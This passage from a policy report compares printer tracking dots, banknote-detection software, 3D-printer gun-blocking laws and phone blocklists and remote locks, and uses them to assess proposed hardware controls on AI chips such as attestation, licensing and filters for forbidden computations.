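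EFF asked its supporters to send in test pages. Seth Schoen, a staff technologist, compared the dots on DocuColor pages with help from an intern and two volunteers, and they found "a simple way to read the pattern", according to EFF's *Tiny Dots Show Where and When You Made Your Print*. EFF announced the result in the week of 19 October 2005, as *Advocates crack printer identifier code* (2005) reported, and put a free decoding program online. By then the Secret Service had admitted that the marks were part of a deal with selected makers, but said it used them only in counterfeiting investigations.

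The DocuColor code had no secret key, so once EFF published the layout, anyone with a microscope could read the code on any colour page these machines had ever printed. Attestation in an AI chip doesn't have this weakness, because it depends on a private key.

EFF also tested printers from other makers, using pages that its supporters sent from about a dozen countries. Its *List of printers which do or do not display tracking dots* covers about 200 models. Roughly two-thirds showed dots, about 50 did not, and a few were unclear. Price made little difference. Schoen had seen the dots on Dell printers that cost as little as $299, according to Tom's Hardware's *Electronic Frontier Foundation decodes printer tracking dots*.

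EFF warned that its list could be wrong in either direction. In a few cases, dots on a page might come from the way a printer mixes colours, and a page without visible dots might carry another mark that nobody outside the industry knows how to find. In 2015 EFF advised readers to assume that all modern colour laser printers include tracing information, and in 2017 it repeated that this appeared likely, whether or not the marks were yellow dots. EFF no longer updates the list.

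The largest later study supports that caution. Timo Richter and Stephan Escher, computer scientists in Dresden, analysed 1,286 prints from 141 printers by 18 manufacturers and found types of pattern that nobody had described before, according to TU Dresden's *Yellow dots identify printers* (2018). They also released a tool that masks the marks. Some of the prints came from a German research centre that had studied the marks in 2005, so the sample included fairly old machines. Most of the manufacturers they asked about the practice declined to comment. One referred them to Germany's central bank and to the Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group, which central banks run jointly, but neither could tell them anything.

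### Has it caught counterfeiters?

The Dutch search of 2004 shows that police have used the dots against counterfeiters. But no government, police force or printer maker seems to have published an evaluation of them, and there are no public figures for how many forgeries police traced this way or how many convictions followed.

Europol ran the central register, so its reports are the obvious place to look for successes. The section on forged money in Europol's *Annual Report 2007* (2008) describes conferences and police operations but never mentions printer marks. Its longest example is an illegal print shop in Bogotá, where police arrested nine people and seized 15 machines, 57 printing plates and more than 400 negatives. Those are the tools of offset printing, which leaves no yellow dots.

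Europol's review of 2009, which the Council of the European Union (2010) circulated, comes slightly closer. It lists forensic work on the origin of forgers' materials and devices among Europol's services, but gives no figures or cases for that work. It also describes two large raids, neither of which it attributes to printer marks. In Bulgaria, police broke up a group of 17 people who had distributed forged notes with a face value of about €16 million. In Spain, police seized materials for more than 660 million forged euros from a gang that had spent over €400,000 on equipment. Cronin (2005), summarising an unpublished Europol paper for the newspaper European Voice, reported that some forgery networks had hired professional printers.

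Criminals like these can afford commercial presses, so the marks probably matter most against amateurs who forge notes on an office copier. Police may not have used the marks heavily even in those cases. When the JBMA proposed charges for upgrading BITMAP, the central banks' working party found the charges reasonable given the software's limited use.

Police may also have kept their successes quiet to protect the method, so the lack of published cases is only weak evidence that it failed. But secrecy also made the system less effective, because hidden dots cannot deter a forger who has never heard of them. It may also have kept the tracing method from police who needed it. Salim, who works in the forgery research department of Egypt's justice ministry, and Abdalla wrote in 2019 that no laboratory in the world could reliably trace a forgery to its colour laser printer. European police had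 been doing so for some 25 years. If Egypt's specialists did not know that, and had to work out the marks on Ricoh machines for themselves, the system had done little to help them.

### Use beyond banknotes

The dots appear on every colour page, so police can trace a letter or a leaflet as easily as a forged note. By 2007 Europol was handling more requests about documents than about forged euros, according to *Tracking dots in printers*. The blogger doesn't give totals or say what kinds of document these were. Many may have been forged passports and visas, which most people would consider a fair target. Still, the makers and central banks had justified the system as a way to protect currency, and nobody appears to have debated the wider use in public.

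More police forces also came to use the marks. Czech police experts named Ukraine and Turkey among the countries that asked Europol for help most often, and instructors including Europol staff gave Russian police BITMAP training. EFF's lawyer Lee Tien had warned in 2005 that the dots would make it "easier for governments to find dissenters", as the Soviet Union had found authors of underground pamphlets by other means. He did not cite a case in which the dots had been used this way.

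### Did the dots identify Reality Winner?

The most frequently cited case is that of Reality Winner, a contractor for the US National Security Agency (NSA). In 2017 she printed a classified report on Russian interference in the 2016 election and mailed it to The Intercept, a news site. The Intercept showed a copy to the government while checking the story, then published a scan. Outside researchers found yellow dots in the scan that encoded a printer's serial number and a time on 9 May 2017.

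Many people concluded that the dots had given Winner away. IBTimes UK's *Printer yellow dot tracking* said the dots "could" lead the authorities straight to her. TU Dresden went further in the notice about its study, stating that investigators had reportedly identified her, and a court convicted her, on the basis of the dots. The claim about the conviction cannot be right, because the university published the notice on 21 June 2018, five days before she pleaded guilty.

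The FBI's affidavit of June 2017, which set out the grounds for Winner's arrest, gives a different account and does not mention dots. The copy had visible creases, which suggested that someone had printed the report and carried it out of a secure building. The agency that produced the report then checked its records and found that six people, including Winner, had printed it. Of the six, only Winner's desk computer showed email contact with the news site.

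Investigators may also have read the dots without mentioning it, and no trial examined how they found Winner because she pleaded guilty. But they did not need the dots, which could have identified the printer and the time of printing, because the agency's logs already listed everyone who had printed the report. The case is good evidence that the marks survive on leaked documents and that outsiders can read them, but not that they have ever exposed a leaker.

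### The legal position

Satu Hassi, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, asked the European Commission whether the printer makers' conduct, including what they told customers, was consistent with EU data protection and consumer law, OUT-LAW reported. Franco Frattini, the commissioner for justice, replied on 23 January 2008 that he knew of no specific law on the subject, either at EU level or in any member state (*Answer given by Mr Frattini on behalf of the Commission*, 2008). He added that information from tracking a page is not necessarily personal data, but that tracking might violate the rights to privacy and to the protection of personal data to the extent that it allowed someone to identify an individual.

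Reports of Frattini's answer, such as The Register's *Secret printer ID codes may breach EU privacy laws* (2008), emphasised the possible violation, but he had not called the practice unlawful or announced any action. TU Dresden gives the remark more authority than it had by attributing it to the European Parliament as a conclusion, when it was one commissioner's written reply to one member. The EU's stricter General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since May 2018, covers information that can be linked to an identifiable person. That would seem to include a serial number in a seller's customer records. No court appears to have ruled on the dots under either the old rules or the new ones.

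In the United States, too, no law or regulation requires makers to track printer users, and none prevents them from stopping or from letting customers opt out, according to Schneier on Security's *Analysis of Printer Watermarking Techniques* (2014). EFF pointed out in 2005 that no law prevented the government from misusing the information either.

Since 2005, the American public has learned about printer marking largely through freedom-of-information requests. EFF sent requests to ten federal agencies, and the Bureau of Engraving and Printing released documents in December 2008. The Secret Service later answered a request by naming printer companies that cooperated with it, according to *FOIA Request Shows Which Printer Companies Cooperated With US Government*, a post by Dave_Minsky on the technology site Slashdot.

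### Why the marking survived exposure

Opponents had no law to repeal or challenge. Governments could point out that they had not ordered the marking. The makers could say, as Epson told OUT-LAW in 2005, that they were cooperating with the authorities against counterfeiting and could not discuss the details.

Customer pressure was also unlikely to work. EFF supported a campaign called Seeing Yellow, which asked printer owners to complain to the makers. A company that gave in would have pleased a small number of customers but risked the import restrictions that Crean described. Owners who objected could not easily switch to a competitor, because most makers' printers marked their pages and nobody could be sure that the others did not.

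The marks also have no effect that most users would notice. The page looks the same, the printer works normally, and police will never examine the great majority of what people print. The harm EFF described falls on the few people who need to stay anonymous, and they may have good reason not to complain in public.

In 2015 EFF offered to publish any manufacturer's statement that its colour laser printers did not trace their output. EFF's list contains no such statement.

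## Can a printer be made to refuse a forbidden job?

Tracking dots help police only after someone has printed a forgery. Central banks also wanted machines to refuse to copy banknotes, and many colour copiers have done so since the 1990s. In 2026 New York and California passed laws that aim to make 3D printers, which build solid objects from digital design files, recognise gun parts and refuse to print them.

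According to ABC7 New York's *New law for New York aims to stop 3D printed ghost guns* (2026), Manhattan district attorney Alvin Bragg said 3D printers would not make guns, much as commercial printers do not print US currency. The aims are similar, but a machine can recognise a banknote far more easily than a gun part.

### How machines recognise a banknote

Central banks control both the banknote and the means of detecting it. They add a digital watermark to the note's artwork, a pattern that software can read but people don't notice. Participating scanners, copiers and image editors check for the watermark and stop if they find it. According to Mitchell's *Digimarc CDS Contract Extended*, the user then sees a message that the application does not support unauthorised processing of banknote designs, and is sent to a website about the law on reproducing money. Notes from before a central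 bank adopted the watermark don't carry it, so coverage grew only as new designs replaced old ones.

The Central Bank Counterfeit Deterrence Group (CBCDG), an association of 36 central banks and note printers, runs this Counterfeit Deterrence System. It grew out of a study group on copying from the early 1990s, apparently the one that negotiated the tracking dots. By 2000 concern had spread from copiers to home computers and scanners. The CBCDG says that in May of that year the central bank governors of the G10, a group of eleven large economies, authorised work on a system for these devices. The American firm Digimarc supplies the watermark technology under a contract that runs to the end of 2029.

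No American law requires manufacturers to use the system. CBCDG's *Banknotes & Counterfeit Deterrence* describes adoption as voluntary and states that the technology cannot track what anyone does with a computer. The central banks gave the code to the imaging industry free of charge, under confidentiality agreements. Route Fifty's *Federal Reserve fights digital counterfeiters* (2004) reported that, because of those agreements, a US Federal Reserve spokeswoman would not disclose how many companies used it.

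### The complaints of 2004

Few people notice a printer's yellow tracking dots, but users notice at once when software refuses to open a file. Adobe put the banknote-detection code into Photoshop CS in October 2003, and the central banks asked the company not to publicise it. The secret lasted about three months. On 7 January 2004 Kevin Connor of Adobe wrote, in an email that EFF later published, that the "online outcry" had begun, a little later than he had expected. Adobe had a communication kit, but Connor found that it dealt mainly with press inquiries and phone calls and had no statement to post in an online forum, where customers were complaining.

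Two days later Adobe admitted that it had added the feature at the request of regulators and bankers. The Associated Press reported that the move had "angered scores of customers" (reproduced on the mailing list Politech, 2004). MIT Technology Review's *Adobe Booby Traps Photoshop to Thwart Counterfeiters* said Photoshop was apparently the first consumer software with such a feature. Adobe's spokesman said other imaging programs already had it, which is plausible because their makers would also have had reason to keep quiet.

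Security experts disagreed about the feature, according to the Associated Press' *Adobe Quietly Incorporated Government-Developed Anti-counterfeit Measures* (2004). Bruce Schneier praised it. Gene Spafford of Purdue University thought Adobe should have told its customers about it prominently, and he wondered how closely the company had been able to study code it had not written.

The software also blocked lawful work. The Register's *Adobe anti-counterfeiting code trips up kosher users* (2004) reported that Photoshop blocked Jason Sheldon, a graphic designer, from using images of Bank of England notes even though he had the bank's written permission to reproduce them. The program correctly detected a banknote but had no way to take his permission into account.

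Despite the anger, Adobe kept the feature and promised to explain it on its website. Adobe's *Photoshop and CDS* still tells customers that Photoshop will not open detailed images of banknotes. Adobe could probably withstand the complaints easily because most Photoshop users never need to edit such images.

### Counterfeits made with office equipment

The National Research Council's *Counterfeit Deterrent Features for the Next-Generation Currency Design* (1993) attributed 90% of counterfeits to lithography, the family of commercial printing methods that includes offset. In 1995 digital equipment, such as colour copiers and printers, accounted for less than 1% of the counterfeit notes that turned up in the United States. By 2002 its share was nearly 40%, according to the US Treasury's *Deterrence Fact Sheet*. By 2005 it was 54%, compared with nearly 35% worldwide, according to the National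 Academies' *Is That Real?* (2006).

According to a later Secret Service figure in Nextgov's *How Inkjet Printers Are Changing the Art of Counterfeit Money* (2014), nearly 60% of the $88.7 million in counterfeit currency that authorities recovered in the United States in the previous fiscal year came from inkjet or laser printers. One woman pleaded guilty to making up to $20,000 in fake notes over two years with a Hewlett-Packard printer.

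Forgers therefore kept moving to office equipment while makers were installing detection. The shift then slowed. The digital share rose by almost 40 percentage points in the seven years to 2002, and by about 20 in the following eleven, after Photoshop had adopted the system. The slowdown is weak evidence that the software helped, because growth usually slows once a method accounts for most cases, and because the last figure is based on the value of the notes and the earlier ones on their number.

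The figures don't show that detection failed either, because a share doesn't indicate whether forgery as a whole rose or fell, and nobody knows how many people gave up when a machine refused. The central banks claim only that the system is one of several layers of protection, alongside the security features that people can check by eye. As with the tracking dots, there seems to be no public evaluation of the system.

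### The New York and California laws

Americans can make a working gun at home from parts without serial numbers. Police call these "ghost guns" because they can't trace them through sales records. Police submitted about 1,600 privately made guns from crimes to federal authorities in 2017 and nearly 27,500 in 2023. Lieb (2026), in the Associated Press story *Some people are making guns with 3D printers*, took these numbers from a Justice Department report and noted that it did not specify how many of the guns came from 3D printers. The rise may partly reflect police submitting more of the guns they find.

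Supporters of the laws can point to individual seizures. Moms Demand Action's *Leading the Way* (2026), a press release from a gun-safety campaign, lists several from California, including one of 27 finished or nearly finished 3D-printed guns in an 18-year-old's bedroom in San Jose. These cases show that people print guns, but not what proportion of crime guns are printed.

New York's governor signed the state's law on 27 May 2026 as part of a budget bill, according to LegiScan's *NY S09005* (2026). California's governor signed Assembly Bill 2047 on 26 September. Neither state has yet decided how a printer should recognise a gun. Both laws leave that to experts, and the duty to install the technology starts only if the experts conclude that it is possible.

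| | New York | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who defines detection | A working group of experts convened by state agencies, then a state agency | ASTM International, a private standards body, then the state Department of Justice |
| Time allowed | 90 days to convene, a year to make recommendations, nine months to write rules | 24 months to write guidance or rules once a suitable ASTM standard exists |
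| When the sales duty starts | One year after the rules | One year after the guidance or rules |
| What would stop it | The group finds blocking "not technologically feasible" | ASTM publishes no standard by 1 July 2029, or its standard does not show feasibility |
| Exemption | Gunsmiths with both state and federal licences | Printers used only to make entertainment props |

*Firearm prevention technology requirements for three-dimensional printers* (New York State Senate, 2026) sets deadlines that add up to about three years, so New York's duty would begin around mid-2029. California's start date depends on when ASTM publishes a standard. If ASTM publishes by July 2027 and the department takes its full 24 months, the duty begins in mid-2030. If ASTM publishes just before the 2029 cut-off, the duty could begin as late as mid-2032.

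Earlier versions of the California bill were stricter. From December 2029, the June version would have banned sales of printers without the technology. It would also have made it a crime to disable the blocking to make guns. Legislators dropped the criminal provision in July, and in August they replaced the fixed date with a condition that ASTM first publish a standard. In the trade-press article *California Enacts 3D Printing Law With Standards Requirement*, Stevenson (2026) expects that ASTM will never issue a standard because the task is impossible, and calls the law "effectively neutered". The Chip Security Act has a similar escape clause, since it would require only techniques feasible when it takes effect.

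Neither law requires owners to alter printers they already have. The final California text, in CalMatters' *AB 2047* (2026), applies when someone sells a printer or transfers it for payment. It has no express exemption for second-hand machines, so an owner could keep an old printer but might not be able to sell it lawfully once the duty begins, though the department may add exceptions. Bill Decker of the Association of 3D Printing told Lieb that more than 3 million 3D printers already exist worldwide, and some new ones cost a few hundred dollars.

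### False refusals, missed parts and privacy

The likely method is to compare the shape in a design file with a library of known gun parts and reject close matches. New York's law authorises the state to build such a library, including scans of guns that police have seized, and share it with printer makers and software developers. Julian Chultarsky of Physna, a company that sells software for searching by shape, told Lieb the technique is "mature" and ready for this use. He has a commercial interest in saying so, though searching a catalogue for similar parts is an established use of such software.

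The objection is that similar shapes can have very different purposes. Rory Mir of EFF gave as examples a harmless pipe and an S-shaped wall hanger, which might resemble a part that converts a semi-automatic weapon into a machine gun. Fabbaloo's *California's AB 2047 3D Printer Bill Is Weakened* (2026) argues that a part's geometry does not reveal the intent behind it, which is what matters. The NRA-ILA's *California* (2026), from the lobbying arm of the National Rifle Association, relays the view of 3D-printing professionals that such blocking cannot be built. That claim seems too strong if it means that software could not catch an exact copy of a well-known gun file, but it is more persuasive about unfamiliar designs.

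A stricter filter would miss fewer gun parts but refuse more lawful jobs. When gun parts are rare, even a small error rate can block many more lawful jobs than gun parts. Suppose one print job in 10,000 is a gun part, and a filter catches 99% of gun parts while wrongly refusing 1% of everything else. In a million jobs, it would stop 99 of the 100 gun parts and refuse 9,999 lawful jobs, about 100 for every gun part. These rates are invented because nobody has published real ones, but most refused jobs would be lawful under most plausible assumptions.

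Decker's industry association backs both laws, but he told Lieb that the approach is "not going to work", because criminals will alter their designs or print elsewhere. Gun-safety campaigners could reply that a filter can be useful without stopping experts. Everytown for Gun Safety, for example, is concerned about children and people with felony convictions, who cannot legally buy a gun. A filter that stopped only unmodified files might still stop some of them, unless they already owned an older printer.

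In *Don't Repeat NY's 3D Printing Blunder*, Mir (2026) calls New York's requirement "surveillance and censorship". The statute does not order printers to report refused jobs. But it defines the detection algorithm as a "software service", which leaves room for a system that sends each design to a company's server. Mir told Lieb that such a system would put people's artistic and proprietary designs at risk. The privacy risk will depend largely on whether the rules require the check to run inside the printer. The banknote system avoids the problem because it only has to look for a known mark.

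### Why banknotes are easier

A central bank issues only a few banknote designs and can change them so that machines recognise them more easily. No ordinary document would carry the watermark by accident, so the software rarely mistakes something else for money. Its errors are about whether a use is permitted, as in Sheldon's case. A forger can't alter the design much to avoid detection, because a fake note has to look like the real one to be worth anything.

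A gun part has to fit and work, but it doesn't have to look like any particular model, and anyone can draw a new one. The state cannot watermark designs that it did not create and whose makers want to avoid detection. Its library of forbidden designs would therefore always lag behind the newest ones, and adding designs to the library would increase the number of lawful objects that resemble something in it.

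Adoption also differs between copiers and 3D printers. In the early 1990s, central banks could negotiate with a few makers of expensive copiers through one trade association. 3D printers are cheap, and many owners run open-source software they can modify. According to Tom's Hardware's *California Assembly passes 3D printer bill*, EFF argued that the California bill's earlier ban on bypassing the filter would in effect have criminalised such software.

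### Recognising a forbidden computation

Most proposals for AI chips don't require the chip to recognise a forbidden job. A location check measures distance whatever the chip is calculating, and a limit on the links between chips applies to every calculation. The gun laws resemble a more ambitious idea, a chip that would check its own computations and refuse forbidden ones, such as training a dangerous model. The hardware that BIS asked about in October 2023 might have to do this, and so might a FlexHEG processor, depending on the rules governments gave it.

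A forbidden computation, like a gun part, has lawful lookalikes. Training a model, running a model, and many scientific simulations all consist largely of multiplying big tables of numbers. A chip might detect that it is part of a very large training run from the amount of data it exchanges with other chips. But whether the resulting model is dangerous depends on its training data and how people use the model, and the arithmetic reveals little about either. Developers also change their methods constantly, so a filter based on today's training runs would go out of date. Nvidia has tried a narrower version of the idea, a limiter meant to slow cryptocurrency mining on its gaming cards.

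False refusals would also do more harm on AI chips than on printers. A hobbyist whose printer rejects a wall hanger loses an afternoon, but a wrongful refusal in a data centre could halt a calculation running on thousands of chips that cost $25,000 or more each. Makers and customers would probably press for a lenient filter, which would miss more of the forbidden work.

The proposed digital licence for chips is closer to the banknote system, since the chip would look for a signature that the authority had issued. The chip would check whether its owner had permission, which Photoshop could not do for Sheldon, but this check would not reveal what the licensed owner was computing.

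## Do blocklists and remote locks stop phone theft?

Controls on stolen phones only have to identify the phone, not what its user is doing. Mobile networks keep blocklists of stolen phones, and phone makers offer remote locks. Both are meant to make stolen phones so hard to sell that thieves stop taking them.

Phone thefts fell in several cities after Apple introduced its lock in 2013, but London still had 81,439 phone thefts and robberies in 2024, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low* (2026).

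### How a blocklist works

A phone gives the network two identifiers when it connects. The SIM card identifies the customer for billing, and the IMEI identifies the handset. Cancelling a stolen phone's SIM card stops the thief from adding calls to the owner's bill, but the phone still works with a new SIM card, so networks need to block the handset too.

*Preventing phone theft and robbery* (Farrell, 2015), a criminologist's review, describes how blocklists should work. The owner reports the theft, and the network cancels the SIM card and adds the phone's IMEI to its blocklist. The networks in each country combine their lists every day in a national register. The national registers feed an international database, created in 1996 and run by the GSMA, the mobile networks' trade association. Each network then downloads the combined list and refuses any phone on it. If an owner reports a theft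 on Monday, the phone should be blocked on every participating network by Tuesday.

A stolen phone may never be blocked because the victim doesn't report it. Victims without insurance gain little by reporting a theft, because blocking the phone mostly benefits other people. Some don't know their phone's IMEI, which the Metropolitan Police advises owners to write down (*Met Police urges phone manufacturers to fix security issues fuelling thefts*). Networks may also neglect to block phones. In 2006 Britain's networks promised to block at least 80% of stolen handsets and to share the numbers within 48 hours. The industry evaluated itself and claimed success, but Farrell would have preferred an independent evaluation.

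### Missing countries and altered numbers

The larger weakness is that blocked phones can still be used abroad. Farrell cites Canadian wireless industry figures showing that in 2012 only eight countries had connected all their networks to the international database, and 16 more had connected some. The United States and Canada adopted blocking in 2013. By Farrell's count, a phone blocked in one country would still work in all but ten others. The main destinations for stolen phones had little or no blocking.

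Coverage was still poor ten years later. Darren Scates, the Metropolitan Police's chief digital officer, told a House of Commons hearing on phone theft that the GSMA scheme reached only about 10% of the world's network operators, with significant gaps in Africa, the Middle East and the Far East (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Blocking worked fairly well in Britain, and he thought this was probably why most stolen phones now left the country.

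Criminals can also give a stolen phone a different IMEI. Britain made this illegal in 2002, but a 2008 study that Farrell cites estimated that at least 5%, and perhaps 8%, of phones in use in Britain had altered numbers. That would be millions of phones. Without an earlier estimate, we can't tell whether the law reduced the practice, but it clearly didn't end it.

An altered phone needs a number that networks will accept, so it carries a copy of a legitimate phone's IMEI. Networks can look for duplicates, since no two phones should have the same number. Vodafone Ireland did this and blocked the phones it found. Farrell thought other networks could do the same fairly easily. He also expected buyers who had ignored the likely origin of a cheap phone to be more careful after it stopped working.

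Altering a phone's IMEI helps a thief because the phone reports the number without having to prove it. Attestation would be a stricter test for AI chips, but a serial number on a chip's label, which an inspector might check, is more like an IMEI.

### Apple's lock and the state laws

Apple added Activation Lock to iPhones in September 2013. An iPhone has to contact Apple's servers during setup, and if the lock is on, the phone will not activate without the password of the owner's Apple account. The lock therefore works in every country, including those whose networks ignore the international blocklist. Nvidia does not have this control over its AI chips, because they can run without contacting the company. A chip maker would gain similar control if its chips needed a digital licence that it had to renew.

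At first, owners had to turn the lock on themselves, but Apple made it the default with the iPhone 6 in autumn 2014. Samsung put a lock on a few models in 2013, but Consumer Reports' *Smartphone thefts drop as kill switch usage grows* (2015) found that Android phones in general still lacked one in June 2015. By then, Minnesota and California had passed laws requiring manufacturers to make progress on anti-theft features by 1 July 2015.

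Farrell quotes a 2013 news report that American phone networks had rejected a kill switch and that officials had accused them of protecting their income from phone insurance. He also noticed a weakness in the proposed US legislation. It required that owners be able to reactivate a phone they got back, so the lock had to be reversible, and Farrell warned that criminals might learn to reverse it too.

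### Did the locks reduce theft?

In February 2015 officials in three cities credited the locks with large falls in theft. AFP's *Smartphone kill switches credited with stifling theft* (2015) gave these figures:

| City | iPhones | All phones |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Robberies down 40% in 2014 | Robberies down 27% in 2014 |
| New York | Robberies down 25% | Robberies down 16% |
| London | No separate figure | Monthly thefts down by half since September 2013 |

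iPhone robberies fell faster than phone robberies as a whole, as one would expect if Apple's lock was responsible. What happened to other phones depends on how many of the stolen phones were iPhones. If iPhones made up half, robberies of other phones fell by about 14% in San Francisco and 7% in New York. In that case something else, such as better policing, was probably also at work. But if iPhones made up more than about two-thirds, robberies of other phones rose, which would suggest that some thieves had switched to phones without a lock.

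The figures also come from London's mayor, San Francisco's district attorney and New York's attorney general, who jointly chaired Secure Our Smartphones, an initiative that had pressed phone makers to add the locks. They did not compare their cities with places where few people had iPhones, and the three cities were not a random sample.

Consumer Reports' national survey also shows a drop in thefts, but it is weaker evidence. Consumer Reports estimated that 3.1 million Americans had a phone stolen in 2013 and 2.1 million in 2014, and warned that a slight change in method could account for some of the drop. It had earlier estimated 1.6 million thefts for 2012, a figure Farrell quotes. If all three estimates are right, thefts nearly doubled in a year and then fell by a third, to a level still above that of 2012. Some of this change probably comes from the surveys themselves. Malwarebytes' *Stolen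 iPhones could soon be worth a lot less to thieves* (2026) puts the number of phones stolen in the United States in 2023 at about 1.4 million, but does not name a source.

In London the improvement did not last. The mayor's office said that halving thefts meant 20,000 fewer victims a year, which implies that about 20,000 remained. The 2024 total was about four times that. The two counts may not cover exactly the same offences, but that is unlikely to explain so large a difference. Thefts rose even though Apple says 91% of its British users had Activation Lock on by 2025.

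Something similar may have happened in California. Dion Price, whose company Trustonic sells phone-locking services, told the Commons hearing that the state's mandate had cut thefts by about half but that the effect then "petered out". He blamed the lack of a central body to run the system. His account is weak evidence, because his company provides roughly that service and because he dated the mandate to six or seven years before the hearing, although it had been in force for almost ten.

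### Where London's stolen phones go

About a year before the hearing, the Metropolitan Police (the Met) gave Apple and Google the IMEIs of some 4,000 stolen phones and asked where they had reconnected. The Met concluded that about 75% had gone abroad, with some 28% in Algeria and another 28% in China or Hong Kong. The sample suggests a large trade, at least for London, although Farrell cautioned in 2015 that the trade in stolen phones might turn out smaller than many commentators expected, as the trade in stolen British cars had. The Met's *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks* describes one smuggling group that sent up to 40,000 phones to China in 2024 and 2025, around 40% of all phones stolen in London at the time.

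Missing blocklists explain only part of the demand. A phone from London is also worth more in China because it lacks the restrictions that Chinese authorities place on phones sold there, according to *Police push tech firms to make stolen phones unusable for thieves*, a Sky News report carried by the local radio station Vibe 107.6. Handlers in London were paying £300 to £400 for a stolen phone that cost perhaps £1,000 to £1,300 new, and they would be unlikely to pay that much if they expected it to stay locked.

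Some stolen phones are broken up for spare parts, which neither a blocklist nor an ordinary lock can prevent. Price estimated that this happens to 7% to 9% of stolen phones worldwide. Gary Davis, a senior Apple executive, said that the company had seen significant reuse of parts it believed were stolen, and the committee asked him for the evidence. Since 2024, Apple has linked some parts to the owner's account. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, understood that these parts still work in another phone but less well, so they lose only some of their value.

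Most buyers seem to want a working phone. Commander James Conway of the Met said around three-quarters of the exported phones in the police sample had reconnected abroad. He and Scates both thought the most effective response would be to stop phones from working there.

Arrests alone are unlikely to deter thieves. Sky reports that police recovered 13,998 of the 587,498 phones stolen in London between 2017 and February 2024, or about 2.4%. In 2025 the Met identified and dealt with a suspect in 0.9% of cases of theft from the person.

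Dealing with AI chips taken abroad would be harder than dealing with phones. Scates said Algeria's authorities had been very cooperative in helping the Met track stolen phones. American officials could not expect such help from China with smuggled chips, because the Chinese government wants its companies to have computing power.

### What police asked of Apple and Google

Since October 2023 the Met has been asking Apple and Google to refuse their online services to any phone whose IMEI has been reported as lost or stolen. Unlike a network blocklist, such a block would not depend on the country where the phone ended up. The police also want phones to display their IMEI, so that an officer who stops a suspect can check on the spot whether a phone is stolen.

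Neither Davis nor Google's representative, Simon Wingrove, ruled out the request. Davis told the committee that Apple feared false reports because more than 1,000 people a month already try to impersonate its customers to obtain their data or delete their accounts, sometimes for blackmail. Wingrove said that Google already locked stolen phones through the owner's Google account, and that the IMEI list belonged to the networks, so the whole industry would have to decide whether to use it for another purpose.

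The Met had anticipated the objection about false reports and put it to Vodafone, which said it saw no significant abuse of network blocking and could reverse any mistake. This is fairly reassuring, but a block by Apple or Google would apply worldwide, so it would be more useful to a blackmailer than a block by British networks.

MPs suspected a commercial motive, since a theft victim usually buys another phone and the new owner of the stolen one may also pay for services. Davis denied that Apple benefited, and Wingrove said that customers chose phones partly for their protection against theft. Farrell had described the same incentive in 2015. He noted that the industry had quickly stopped criminals from cloning phones to make free calls, a fraud that cost the networks themselves millions. Carmakers, by contrast, often improved their locks and immobilisers only after governments regulated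 them or published league tables of the most stolen models. Car theft then fell by around three-quarters in many rich countries.

Nvidia's position is closer to that of the phone makers. The company has usually sold a smuggled chip before anyone diverts it, so the smuggling harms US policy rather than Nvidia's sales.

Zotovic had a different objection. She feared that if stolen phones lost only part of their value, organised gangs might steal more of them to earn the same amount. She therefore favoured measures that made stolen phones worthless. Her argument may apply to gangs that need a steady income, but less to an opportunist deciding whether a theft is worth the risk.

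In October 2025 the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, wrote to the Home Secretary and accused Apple, Google and Samsung of failing to make stolen phones less valuable, according to BBC News' *Tech bosses could stop mobile phone theft, say MPs*. Google replied that it had invested in advanced theft protection. In March 2026 a Home Office minister gave a cautious written answer that recognised the "important role" of technical solutions, according to Parallel Parliament's *Mobile Phones* (2026). The same month the Met's commissioner, Sir Mark Rowley, told the companies that the police would ask for legislation if they did not act.

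### Registering phones before sale

Price proposed registering every phone's IMEI on import and enrolling the phone in a lock before anyone first turned it on. Owners would not have to set anything up, just as drivers don't have to turn on a car's immobiliser. Trustonic already does this for network operators, retailers and lenders in 35 countries, and Samsung has used a similar lock on stolen televisions.

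Trustonic's best result comes from a customer in Mexico that sold phones on credit. Fraud, theft and unpaid loans had affected 35% of the phones it financed, and Price said this fell to less than 1% in 18 months. That is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from customers repaying loans to keep their phones working. When a single company adopted the system, theft tended to move to its competitors, generally after six to nine months. Trustonic's customers in Mexico now include all the network operators and the two largest retailers.

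Farrell was less worried about displacement. He cites a review that found that good crime prevention usually moves little crime elsewhere and often reduces it nearby. The two accounts can both be right, because a thief who gives up on one shop can easily find the same phones in the next, while many other thefts depend on an opportunity that has no close substitute.

Price acknowledged that his scheme could not cover phones people already owned. In 2025, India instead ordered phone makers to preinstall an app that let owners block lost phones.

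### Apple's changes in 2026

In June 2026 the Met and Apple announced that they were sharing data on stolen phones to see whether the phones came back into use. Apple had also strengthened Stolen Device Protection, which restricts changes to an iPhone's security settings when the phone is away from familiar places such as home and work, and has now made it the default. It was still optional at the time of the 2025 hearing, and 55% of users had turned it on. To explain why Apple did not impose it, Davis told the hearing that his wife had dropped her phone, breaking the face-recognition camera, and had to go home before she could unlock it.

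Activation Lock has been on by default since 2014, although IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* (2026) describes the change as Apple switching on a kill switch by default. 9to5Mac's *Apple working with British police to tackle iPhone theft*, citing the BBC, reports that illicit software had let criminals get round the lock, reset stolen iPhones and sell them abroad as new. Farrell's 2015 warning had proved correct. Rowley said that security flaws had allowed most stolen phones to come back into use until a few months earlier, but that only a minority now did. Apple believes it has "cracked" the problem.

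The size of the improvement is unclear. IBTimes UK reported that reactivations fell by around 60%. The Met said only that a "significant number" of phones in a recent sample, whose size it didn't give, had not been successfully reactivated. Rowley also said that the "vast majority" of phones stolen in recent weeks had not been reset. Some of those phones may not have reached a buyer yet, since shipping a phone abroad and finding someone to unlock it takes time.

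Phone theft in London has fallen, but the fall began before Apple's change. The Met counted 71,867 thefts and robberies in 2025, 12% fewer than in 2024, and Conway had already reported an early decline at the June 2025 hearing. From January to August 2026 there were 39,793, down 19% from the same months of 2025. The Met called this a "four-year low" because its August figure, 3,963, was the lowest for that month since 2022, but August 2022 was lower, at 3,311.

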